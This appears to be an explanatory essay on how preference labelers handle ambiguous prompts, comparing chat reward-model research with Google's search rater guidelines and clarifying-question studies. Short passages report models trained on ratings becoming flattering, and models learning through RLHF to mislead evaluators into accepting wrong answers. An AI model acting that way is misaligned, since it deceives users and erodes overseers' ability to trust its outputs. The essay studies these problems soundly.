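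Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned scores will normally rank the answers by average value. Ambiguous prompts tend to break this condition, because an answer about one meaning is very good for some readers and useless for others, while the value of an answer that covers both meanings varies much less.

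Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank answers correctly by their average value. Suppose Y were worth only 0.1 to each group. A-readers would still pick X and B-readers would still pick Y, so the labels would not change, but X would now be the better answer on average.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much value can be lost this way. It defines distortion as the best average value any assistant could achieve, divided by the average value the trained assistant achieves. In the 60/40 example, distortion is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. The paper describes standard training as fitting a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices.

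Their labelers sometimes pick the answer they like less, especially when the two are close. This can help. A-readers in the example have little at stake, so some of them would probably pick Y, and if more than one in six did, Y would win overall. The number β measures how decisively labelers choose. When β is large and each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. For standard preference training, the worst case is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when the developer also keeps the assistant close to the original model, as is usual. Nash learning from human feedback, a different training method, achieves roughly β/2 even with that constraint. But these are worst cases over every possible population of users, so they don't show how large the distortion is for an ordinary ambiguous prompt.

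### A reward model that predicts disagreement

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the reward model predict a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. One version predicts an average and a spread, and another predicts the probability of each of several values. A wide range is a sign to the developer that something hidden is affecting people's judgments.

They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which people labeled some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Combining the two sets hid which standard each labeler had used. In the average-and-spread version, the answers' text accounted for 89% of the predicted variation in value when the model trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% when it trained only on harmlessness labels, and 53% when it trained on the combined data, so the model detected the conflict between the two standards.

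The researchers then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of them. The new models did slightly worse when judged by their average predictions, at 31% and 32%. When the researchers instead scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, the figures dropped to 20% and 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by only about two points.

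The same cautious scoring would favor Y in the 60/40 example, because Y is never worth less than 0.8 and X is sometimes worth nothing. But the model would first need evidence from other comparisons to learn that X is the risky answer, because a 60% win rate between X and Y is equally consistent with a wide range of values for X, for Y or for both.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later retested the average-and-spread version on two datasets of ordinary requests, with less favorable results. That version matched labelers' picks only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 66% and 68% for standard Bradley-Terry models. Zhang and colleagues' own version, which also learned from ties and from how strongly labelers preferred an answer, matched the standard models' accuracy.

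They also measured how well each model could spot pairs that divided the labelers. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair the labelers agreed on, so guessing scores 50%. Standard models scored 46% and 48%, the 2023 remedy 55% and 57%, and the new version 62% and 58%. A model that predicted the whole distribution of ratings scored 65% on the one dataset where it could be used. This is an improvement, but such a model would still miss many divisive prompts.

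*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests several models of this kind on four datasets where more than one person labeled each pair. The models learn from the share of labelers who chose each answer, which most preference datasets lack. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) has an unusually high number of labelers, at least ten for each of its 2,582 prompts. Ten labels are enough to show that people disagree about a prompt, but not whether they disagree about its meaning or only about the answers.

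### Why labelers disagree

Zhang and colleagues also studied why labelers disagree. They used MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four labels each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, each rated by three to five people. Labelers disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, and the table shows the five most common across the two datasets.

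| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |

Underspecified prompts played a part in about a fifth of the disagreements. One prompt asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what such a server is like, and the other began to act like one. Both readings of the prompt are valid, and a labeler's preference depends on which one they had in mind.

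Multiplying the shares suggests that labelers disagreed on about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs at least partly because the prompt was underspecified. These figures are rough because the samples were small, and they undercount ambiguous prompts because Zhang and colleagues counted a prompt as underspecified only if the two answers addressed different valid readings. If both answers to "Tell me about Mercury" describe the planet, labelers who wanted the metal can't choose an answer about it. If every labeler thinks of the planet, they will agree even when one answer is about the metal.

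Labelers can also interpret their instructions differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Such labelers could agree about what the user wanted and still pick different answers. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotators, and notes that these causes interact.

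*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) suggests that disagreement between raters depends more on the task and the annotators than on the prompts. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers twice, once by rating each answer separately and once by comparing the two. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not in the other. They conclude that very few examples are ambiguous in both formats.

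The study could have missed many prompts with several meanings, because it counted a pair as ambiguous only when two students gave it very different scores, and two people can easily settle on the same reading. In the 60/40 example, two labelers chosen at random would share a reading 52% of the time. Individual students were also inconsistent. The preference implied by each student's separate ratings matched the one they gave in the direct comparison only 60% of the time.

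Even screened experts often disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts labeled each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. When the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too, the two groups still picked opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs.

These differences didn't change the overall ranking of the six chat models in the data, but Jha calculates that with ten models, switching from one group of labelers to the other would change at least one model's rank 86% of the time. Even when the ranking stays the same, the differences could matter for training a reward model, which learns from individual labels. Jha didn't test reward models, but a consistent difference between the groups would probably carry over to them.

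Labelers sometimes disagree only because they must choose one winner. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. Their opening example is a question about Malaysia's independence, which could reasonably be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts at least two answers had majority support, which a label naming a single winner would have hidden.

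That figure is less striking given that participants accepted about 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study is good evidence that people find several answers to a prompt acceptable, but weak evidence that those answers reflect different readings of it. The researchers also chose prompts on which they expected Malaysians of different backgrounds to disagree.

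Developers often use a language model to compare answers, and the model can add its own bias. Zhang and colleagues tested one on underspecified prompts. On average, it gave 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.9 to clarifying questions. An assistant trained or chosen on such scores would avoid asking questions, even where one would serve the user better.

### When the author of the prompt does the rating

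Raters who wrote the prompt themselves don't have to guess what it means. On Chatbot Arena, users enter any prompt they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, or choose "tie" or "both are bad." By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), paid participants also wrote their own prompts and rated the answers, and they filled in a survey about themselves.

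Having people compare answers to their own prompts doesn't solve the 60/40 problem. If 60% of the people who enter a prompt mean A and each person votes for the answer that suits them, X, the answer that fits A, still wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. But their votes do show the share of people who mean each thing, whereas outside labelers who all guess the most likely meaning would give X every vote.

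Knowing the author's identity may not help much either. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to chat with four models, without telling them which was which. They preferred models trained on PRISM ratings to a generic one, but a model adapted to each person's own ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's. Past ratings can reveal someone's lasting tastes, such as a dislike of long answers, but not which Mercury that person has in mind today.

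People who didn't write a prompt can sometimes judge the answers nearly as well as the person who did. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two programmers reviewed 470 conversations in which users had compared two pieces of AI-written code. Their kappa with the original users was 0.61 and 0.72, and their kappa with each other was 0.67. They did far better than the search assessors who guessed intent from the query alone. The programmers could run the code and read the whole conversation, where a user's later messages may well have clarified the first.

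Users and outside annotators sometimes rate an answer differently for reasons other than how they interpret the question. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examined 33 conversations that the two groups had rated very differently. The main reason was differing patience with answers that were too long or too short. A user's advantage as a rater may therefore come partly from knowing their own tastes.

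People who write a prompt know what they asked, but they may be poor judges of whether the answer is true. Expert reviewers agreed with Chatbot Arena users on 72% to 83% of votes, and Chiang and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to users who missed factual errors. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from assistants that could search the web. They favored answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported its claims.

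More recent evidence on citations is mixed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. These people may have known more about the subject or checked more carefully than ordinary users. If so, the difference has little to do with who wrote the prompt.

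People also tend to reward answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers with three language models and found that preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones in every dataset tested, including Chatbot Arena. The models' grades often differed on individual answers but showed the same overall pattern. In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings made models more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that in conversations flagged as potentially disempowering, a higher share of users' ratings than usual were thumbs-up.

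Training on approval can make this worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which preference training made people more likely to approve of a model's answers without making the answers more correct. The evaluators also accepted more wrong answers after the training. Raters can know exactly what a question means and still accept a wrong answer because it is convincing.

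Authors' ratings can also be unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The prompt was clear, but there was little to have an opinion about. The researchers found this extreme case by looking for large inconsistencies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%). This difference is another reason to record the strength of a preference.

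A developer could instead ask users only what they meant. Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, argue that skilled outsiders can notice an ambiguity but can't resolve it. They tested short pop-up questions in a commercial chatbot, asking users about things like their feelings or what they wanted from a product. Users completed 84% of the nearly 55,000 surveys they saw. The surveys didn't cover which of two answers was better, and some of the researchers work for the company that runs the chatbot. But the completion rate suggests that many users would also answer a quick question about which Mercury they meant. Someone better qualified could then check the facts.

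## What can chat labeling take from the search practice?

Developers can't ask every user what they meant, so many preference labels will still come from people who have to guess. Google's search raters also have to guess, but they follow a procedure in their manual. Much of that procedure would work for chat, though some steps need changing because a chat labeler compares two answers instead of scoring one.

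### Listing the readings before judging

Google describes understanding the query as the first step in a rating task. A labeler could list the plausible readings of "Tell me about Mercury" before looking at either answer. If both answers describe the planet, a labeler who reads them first may never think of the metal.

Few chat prompts are ambiguous in this way. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to categorize 3,580 prompts from five datasets that developers use to test chat models, and a prompt could fall into more than one category. Only 1.9% had several interpretations, like "What is a transformer?", while 18% lacked essential information, like "What is the best team in the league?", and 76% were open-ended.

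Labelers who listed only the possible meanings of the words in a chat question would usually find just one. The list also needs to include unstated facts about the user that would change the best answer. For example, "Is coffee good for you?" has one meaning, but an answer about the benefits of antioxidants is wrong for someone whose health condition makes coffee risky.

A list of possible readings can easily get too long. Malaviya and colleagues used language models to write about nine follow-up questions for each prompt that needed more context. A rule in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, suggests a way to shorten the list (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. The example given is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and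 loses all their files. A labeler could likewise keep only the readings that would change which answer is better.

### Telling labelers the context

Developers can also fill in the missing context. Malaviya and colleagues tested this on 1,881 prompts that three language models all judged to need more context. The models wrote follow-up questions with several possible answers each, and GPT-4o chose one answer per question. For the coffee prompt, the added context might be that the user has high blood pressure. In a check by 251 paid annotators, majorities judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

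Three pairs of chat models then answered the prompts. Human raters and language models compared the answers, sometimes with the context and sometimes without it. The human raters covered 100 prompts for each pair of models in each setting, with three raters per prompt.

The researchers measured agreement as the share of raters who gave the majority verdict. When human raters judged the same answers with the context added, their agreement rose from 71% to 75% for one pair of models, from 66% to 71% for another and from 71% to 74% for the third, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Agreement among language models acting as raters rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, and all three increases were significant.

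The human percentages overstate how much people agreed. Three people choosing at random would score 75% on this measure if they never called a tie, and 63% if they called ties as often as they picked each answer. Human agreement was therefore weak without the context and probably still modest with it.

Context also changed some verdicts. The table shows how often each chat model won when raters judged the same answers with and without context. The remaining comparisons were ties.

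| Models compared | Humans, no context | Humans, with context | Language models, no context | Language models, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs. Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 39–53 | 54–46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs. Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 47–47 | 45–55 |
| Gemma 2 27B vs. Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 55–39 | 47–53 |

The language models acting as judges changed their overall winner in all three comparisons, although one had been almost even. The human raters changed theirs in two, but only when the chat models had also seen the context before answering, so the answers themselves were different. The evidence that context changes human verdicts is much weaker for the answers a labeler normally gets, which a model wrote without any extra context.

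There is better evidence that context changes what raters pay attention to. When raters had context, the share of their written justifications that relied on surface features such as style or length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. This modest improvement is useful because length and formatting cause so much of the disagreement between labelers.

The main problem with this method is that the context is invented. A label might show which answer is better for someone with high blood pressure, when the assistant was given only "Is coffee good for you?" If the developer trains a reward model on the label without the context, an answer can score higher because it suits an imaginary person. The developer would need to keep the context with the label, or collect labels under several contexts and weight them by how common each one is. GPT-4o chose its contexts to be consistent, not to match how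 often each situation occurs.

Some developers now write a separate scoring guide, or rubric, for each prompt. In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians wrote criteria for each of 5,000 health conversations, and an answer gains or loses points for each criterion it meets. Some criteria concern whether the assistant asks for missing information. With a rubric, an expert can work out the possible readings of a prompt once, so that each labeler doesn't have to. But if a rubric for "Tell me about Mercury" leaves out the metal, everyone who uses it will make the same mistake.

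### Recording which reading an answer serves

Once a labeler has a list of readings, noting which ones each answer serves takes little extra work. One answer might get the note "planet only" and the other "planet and metal." In the 60/40 example, these notes would have explained the split.

Malaviya and colleagues used a similar step. Human raters who were given the context checked whether each of two answers fit each part of it before choosing between them. When one answer fit more parts than the other, raters agreed 77% to 83% of the time. Those pairs were probably easier to judge, so the checking may not fully explain the agreement.

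According to Google, raters in its side-by-side experiments review the pages in each set of results and evaluate whether they are a helpful match for the query. Chat labelers could also judge each answer separately before comparing the two.

A labeler may still pick a favorite answer first and then record whichever reading justifies it. Collecting the list of readings before showing the answers would make this harder but not impossible. The notes also won't affect the reward model if the developer trains it only on the final choice.

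### Representing likely users

Chat labelers, like search raters, should represent likely users instead of themselves. Google's raters must tell their employer if they don't know those users' language and location well enough to do this.

Representing users is harder in chat because a prompt may come without a locale. People who use a coding tool also mean different things from people who use a homework helper, even when they type the same words. A developer who wants labelers to represent users has to describe those users first.

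Labelers who receive no description of the user will probably imagine people like themselves, and existing answers may favor certain groups. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different kinds of people. The answers seemed to suit Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults best. This evidence is tentative because human ratings of a small sample correlated fairly well with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53), but poorly for income (0.28).

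Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, asks Claude to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and consider which response would be best overall. A search rater does something similar with the query [mercury]. This approach suits an assistant because it usually can't verify who is writing, so its choice of response is in effect a policy for everyone who sends the same words in the same situation.

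Anthropic applies this reasoning to harm as well as helpfulness. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only a tiny share of the people asking would misuse the answer. When the stakes are that high, the number of people with each purpose matters less. Search raters, by contrast, classify a query's meanings mostly by how many users intend each one, and Google handles harmful results with separate rules.

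Anthropic also uses Claude's constitution as a training tool, according to *Claude’s new constitution*. If a developer wants an assistant to consider everyone who might send a message, its labelers should judge answers with all of those people in mind. Otherwise the labels could teach the assistant to serve only the user each labeler imagined.

OpenAI's rules put more weight on finding out what the individual user wants. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in May 2024, listed asking clarifying questions "when necessary" as a default behavior for the assistant. The two approaches are compatible because an assistant has to consider what different people might mean before it can tell whether a question is necessary. Labelers would need to do the same to judge whether an answer that asks a question should be preferred.

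### Looking things up

Chat labelers should look up prompts they don't understand, as search raters do with queries. Google warns raters against relying on its own top results, and a similar warning applies to chat assistants. A labeler who asks an assistant what a prompt means may get only the meanings that assistant already tends to give. If the labels are then used to train the same assistant, it will become more likely to miss the same meanings. A dictionary, an encyclopedia or an ordinary web search is safer, at least as a second source.

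Research takes time, so it is most worthwhile when the labeler doesn't recognize a term or when the two answers are based on different meanings of it.

### Handing back a task

Search raters can give "lack expertise" as their reason for releasing a task. Google's examples include a query about cortisol secretion and one about installing a Minecraft add-on. Google may ask raters for more details depending on the number and type of tasks they release, which presumably discourages them from releasing every difficult one.

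Contractors at the outsourcing company GlobalLogic who rated answers from Google's Gemini reportedly lost much of this freedom in December 2024. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance, says that contractors could previously skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, for example in coding or math. Under the new instructions, they could no longer skip such prompts. They had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand," as quoted by Android Authority, and add a note about their lack of expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful.

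Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* describes concerns that requiring these reviews could make Gemini less accurate on sensitive topics such as healthcare. Google told Engadget that its raters perform many kinds of tasks across its products. The reports don't show whether Gemini's answers got worse.

The new instructions make some sense. Someone who knows no medicine can still tell whether an answer is readable and addresses the question, and if everyone skips the hard prompts, the developer gets few labels for them. But if the labeler must also pick an overall winner, a clear but medically wrong answer can beat a correct one, and the developer may never read the labeler's note. It would be better to collect the labeler's judgment on clarity and have an expert judge accuracy.

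Labelers should return a prompt when they don't understand it, but not merely because it is ambiguous. A labeler can know about both mercury the metal and Mercury the planet and still not know which one the user meant. If labelers returned every ambiguous prompt, the reward model would get no examples of how to handle ambiguity, including when to ask a clarifying question.

### Choosing the lower rating when in doubt

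Google tells raters who can't decide between two Page Quality ratings to use the lower one, and those who can't decide among three to use the middle one. It gives similar advice about the top Needs Met rating, Fully Meets. But it tells raters to lean toward treating a doubtful meaning as reasonable. Chat labelers could combine these rules by leaning toward accepting doubtful readings of a question while being strict about whether an answer fully serves them.

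The rule about lower ratings doesn't apply directly to comparisons. A standard reward model learns only from the difference between two answers' scores, so lowering both by a point would have no effect. The closest equivalent is to record a tie or call one answer only "slightly better." Zhang and colleagues' model could use these labels, since it learned from both kinds.

A tie can reflect careful judgment, even though allowing ties may tempt labelers to avoid hard decisions. In the comparison between Claude and Llama, the share of ties among human raters rose from 4% to 18% when they knew the context.

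### Google's own single answers

Google has also had raters judge single answers. Under guidelines published in December 2017 for Google Assistant's spoken answers, raters considered whether an answer met the user's need, as they would for a web page, but also its length, wording and delivery. Length matters more in speech because listeners can't skim past the parts they don't need. It is also a problem, to a lesser degree, when a written answer covers several meanings.

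Haynes (2025), a search consultant, counted three examples of AI Overviews among the September 2025 additions to the search guidelines. Google rated one Slightly Meets and the other two Fails to Meet.

One new example, which Haynes doesn't count among the three, is especially relevant to chat. A user in Las Vegas searches for [how much does a camel cost]. Google (2025) notes that this person might want the purchase price, locally or around the world, or the ongoing cost of keeping a camel. The result, which Google's comment calls an "overview," appears under Moderately Meets. It is a helpful starting point but doesn't fully address what someone in Las Vegas might want.

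In this example, Google judges one result against several possible needs and marks it down for serving them incompletely, much as chat labelers need to do. For an ordinary web page, Google mostly asks whether the page serves any one reasonable need well. But this is a single example, and Google doesn't say how many of the needs a result must cover to earn Highly Meets.

In another new example, the user instead wants just one fact. For [djokovic fastest serve speed], a result that gives only "over 200 km/h" gets a Slightly Meets rating. The query isn't ambiguous, so related information doesn't make up for the missing exact speed.

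### A form for one ambiguous prompt

The following form uses invented numbers to show how a labeler could combine these steps. The prompt is "What is a transformer?" Answer A is an excellent explanation of the transformer as an AI model design. Answer B briefly explains both the AI design and the electrical device, and mentions the toy robots in passing. The labeler lists the readings and estimates their shares before seeing the answers, then scores each answer from 0 to 10 for each reading.

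| Reading | Estimated share of users | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model design | 50% | 9 | 6 |
| Electrical device | 40% | 0 | 6 |
| Toy and film robots | 10% | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted average | | 4.5 | 5.6 |

The labeler also records "B, slightly better" as the overall preference, notes that they looked up the word in an encyclopedia, and confirms that they know enough to judge both technical explanations. A labeler who thought only of AI would have chosen A.

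The shares are the least reliable entries, but the developer can use the form to check how much they matter. If the share of users who mean the robots stays at 10%, A scores higher than B only when more than about 62% mean the AI design. A tool for programmers could easily pass that threshold while a homework helper falls short, so the same two answers could deserve opposite labels in different products. If a user survey later provides better estimates, the developer can recalculate the averages without having the answers scored again.

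A would probably rate higher on Google's Needs Met scale. An excellent answer about one common meaning qualifies for Highly Meets, while B, which is helpful for two common meanings, would get Moderately Meets. That suits a page of results, but a chat user who gets A sees no other answer. Labelers can borrow Google's way of sorting meanings, but they need to judge each answer against all of the meanings.

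The form requires three estimates and six scores, while an ordinary comparison requires one choice. A developer would probably reserve it for prompts where the better answer depends on how the prompt is interpreted, and use a simpler form for the rest.

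## Where does the search practice fall short for conversations?

Google's Needs Met scale is designed for results that appear alongside others. An excellent page about Mercury the insurer can earn Highly Meets because people who want the planet or the metal will find other links on the search results page. If a chat assistant responds to the bare prompt "mercury" with an equally good answer about only the insurer, most users won't get what they wanted.

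### Using the scale on a lone answer

The table applies both editions of the guidelines to four possible answers. It reuses the invented numbers from earlier, where 60% of users want the planet, 30% the metal and 10% the insurer. Every user finds a brief answer about all three 70% as good as an answer about only the meaning they want.

| Answer to "mercury" | Average value to users | Rating in 2025 | Highest rating in 2012 |
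|---|---|---|---|
| Planet only | 0.6 | Highly Meets | Useful |
| Metal only | 0.3 | Highly Meets | Useful |
| Insurer only | 0.1 | Highly Meets | Relevant |
| All three, briefly | 0.7 | Moderately Meets | Useful |

The 2025 scale gives the first three answers the same rating, although the planet answer serves six times as many people as the insurer answer, and it rates the fourth answer lowest, although it is the best. The slider also allows ratings between the named ones, such as Highly Meets+, so a slightly better written answer about the insurer could outscore the one about the planet. A developer who trained an assistant on these ratings would teach it that all reasonable guesses are equally good, and that guessing is better than covering several meanings.

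A search engine ranks results in a separate step, so it can still put the planet first. When a chatbot gives only one answer, there is no ranking to make up for what the rating leaves out.

The 2012 ladder would do better. It caps ratings for the insurer below those for the planet, and its principle that ratings should reflect how many users a page would help is close to what raters need for judging a lone answer. But it lets the metal score as high as the planet, because both are common meanings. The examples in Google's 2012 edition also pair each page with a single meaning, so the ladder has no rule for an answer that covers several. An assistant trained on it would learn which meaning to guess, but not when to avoid guessing.

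A chat answer is most like a whole page of search results. In Google's side-by-side tests, raters would presumably prefer a page with mixed results to one with only insurance links. These tests are therefore a better model for chat than the Needs Met scale, but the public manual mainly covers how to rate individual web pages and results.

### Earlier messages, files and memory

Suppose a user spends ten minutes asking an assistant about car insurance and then writes, "What about Mercury?" Almost anyone who read the conversation would think of the insurer, although that is a minor interpretation of the word by itself.

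The earlier messages in a conversation can change which meaning of a word is most likely. Suppose that of 1,000 people who ask about Mercury, 100 mean the insurer, and that half of those 100 have just been discussing car insurance, compared with 1% of the other 900. Then 59 people have been discussing car insurance, and 50 of them, or 85%, mean the insurer. A labeler who considered only how often "Mercury" means the insurer overall would mark down the answer that most of those 59 people wanted.

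Search raters get only a little context, such as the user's city. A chat labeler may have to consider forty earlier messages, an attached spreadsheet and something the user mentioned months ago. Few people share all of that context, so the labeler may represent only one user, and web research won't reveal what that user means. The labeler also needs to see everything the assistant saw, which users may not want a stranger to read.

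Context can also mislead, since the same user might switch from asking about insurance to helping a child with homework about the planets. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports that language models asked for clarification less often when they had passages that supported an answer, even though those passages don't show what the user meant. The drop was larger for clear questions, which don't need clarification, than for ambiguous ones, so part of it was an improvement.

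Long conversations may make the problem worse. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that ten language models tested on ClarifyMT-Bench tended to ask too few questions, and that this tendency grew as the conversation went on.

### Asking a question

The Needs Met scale has no rating for a clarifying question. A rater who treated "Which Mercury do you mean?" as a result would have to choose Fails to Meet, because it contains none of the information the user wanted. But asking a clarifying question is sometimes the best response, as the earlier calculation showed.

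Labelers who compare two chat answers have a similar problem. A confident answer about the planet looks more complete than a clarifying question, whose benefit appears only after the user replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why assistants tend to presume one meaning. They propose that each labeler reply to the clarifying question and see the assistant's next answer before deciding whether the question or a direct answer served them better.

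They tested the idea with simulated users, creating one for each answer that human annotators had given to a training question. A clarifying question's score was the share of these users who then got the answer they wanted, and a direct answer's score was the share who wanted that answer. If one user wants the planet, another the metal and a third the insurer, an answer about the planet scores a third, while a good question can score 1. The direct answer wins ties, which discourages pointless questions.

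The researchers trained three small language models and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. For comparison, they also trained versions using an existing reward model, which was trained on 3.8 million ordinary preference labels based only on the first response. The scores below are F1 scores, which are 100 if a system gives exactly the accepted answers and fall if it misses some or adds wrong ones.

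| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference labels | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, first-response labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, next-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, next-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Next-turn labels beat first-response labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points. With Llama 3, using first-response labels did slightly worse than using no preference labels. The scores of systems that answered directly barely changed when they were allowed several guesses.

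Some of the improvement may have little to do with ambiguity. The gain from next-turn labels was about 7 points on unambiguous questions and only 2.5 to 5 on ambiguous ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help even when a question is clear, but the gain could also come from hints, because their simulated users knew the answer they were looking for. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can hint at it without stating it. For example, if a user asks who wrote a certain novel and the assistant asks whether the author is British or American, a simulated user can reply "British," but a real one probably wouldn't know.

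The experiment also changed the labeling method along with the timing. The first-response labels came from a general-purpose reward model, while the next-turn labels came from checking answers against a known list. A second next-turn method, which rated a question by how probable the right answers became after the user's reply, scored 27.2 with Llama 2, slightly below the first-response labels.

Deciding when to ask a clarifying question was harder than asking one. Models that could choose whether to ask did so 56% to 61% of the time and lost most of the improvement. Llama 2's choices matched human judgments of whether a question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The researchers point out that asking is useless if the model can't use the reply, so a good policy won't follow ambiguity exactly. Even so, the model had learned very little about which questions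 are ambiguous.

This scoring also treats every meaning as equally common. Even if 95% of users mean the planet, two thirds of the simulated users mean the metal or the insurer, so the labels favor asking a clarifying question far too often. The tie rule doesn't prevent this, because a question that helps even one simulated user no longer ties with the direct answer. A developer could weight the simulated users by their real shares and subtract a penalty for each question, but would then need to estimate those shares again.

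Other evaluators have written rules for clarifying questions. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates conversations for testing AI judges, includes a criterion that credits an assistant for asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous and answering clear questions "without performative clarification requests."

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) uses a blunter rubric, under which answering "What's the capital" with Paris is unacceptable. That seems right for a question that could be about almost any country, but the rubric would presumably also reject a direct answer when nearly everyone means the same thing. It also groups refusing to answer for lack of information with asking the user to clarify.

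### How often assistants ask

Assistants have started to ask more clarifying questions, at least on some tests. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) reports an average score of 24.2% for this behavior. Twelve older models scored under 10%, while the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the prompt, such as a request to act as a helpful assistant. A labeler who saw it ask a good question in one setting could not assume it would do so in another.

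*Knowing but Not Showing*, from May 2026, is less encouraging. In 80% to 95% of responses, the models answered without asking a question or refusing, although Claude models asked more than others. The two studies' results probably differ partly because of their prompts. The later study used short factual questions, which a model can nearly always answer plausibly, and the researchers judged only whether the model asked a question, not whether asking was worth the user's time.

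Models may also ask poor clarifying questions. *AgentAbstain* cites a test, CLAMBER, in which models struggled to write good ones even after detecting an ambiguity.

### Requests with many open details

"Write a toast for my sister's wedding" has only one meaning, but it leaves open the length, the tone, the audience and which stories to tell. Suppose a request has six such details, and the most likely choice for each is right for 70% of users. If the details are independent, all six choices are right for 0.7⁶ of users, or about 12%. Even the most likely complete reading would then match what few users have in mind, so every reading would be minor under Google's classes. But a draft that makes the most likely choices would get about four of the six details right on average, which may be a good start.

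Most of the prompts that Malaviya and colleagues categorized were open-ended, so open-ended requests are a bigger problem for chat labeling than ambiguous words like "mercury." Search engines get them too. For [small bathroom organization ideas], Google notes that some users want pictures, some want how-to guides and others want both. A results page can include both, but a chatbot asked to write a toast has to pick one length for it.

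Software projects leave even more details open. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that when an agent builds a whole project from scratch, a missing requirement can affect the architecture, the other software the project depends on and the handling of unusual cases. Earlier tests mostly used small functions or repairs to existing code, where a misunderstanding usually affects only a small part of the code.

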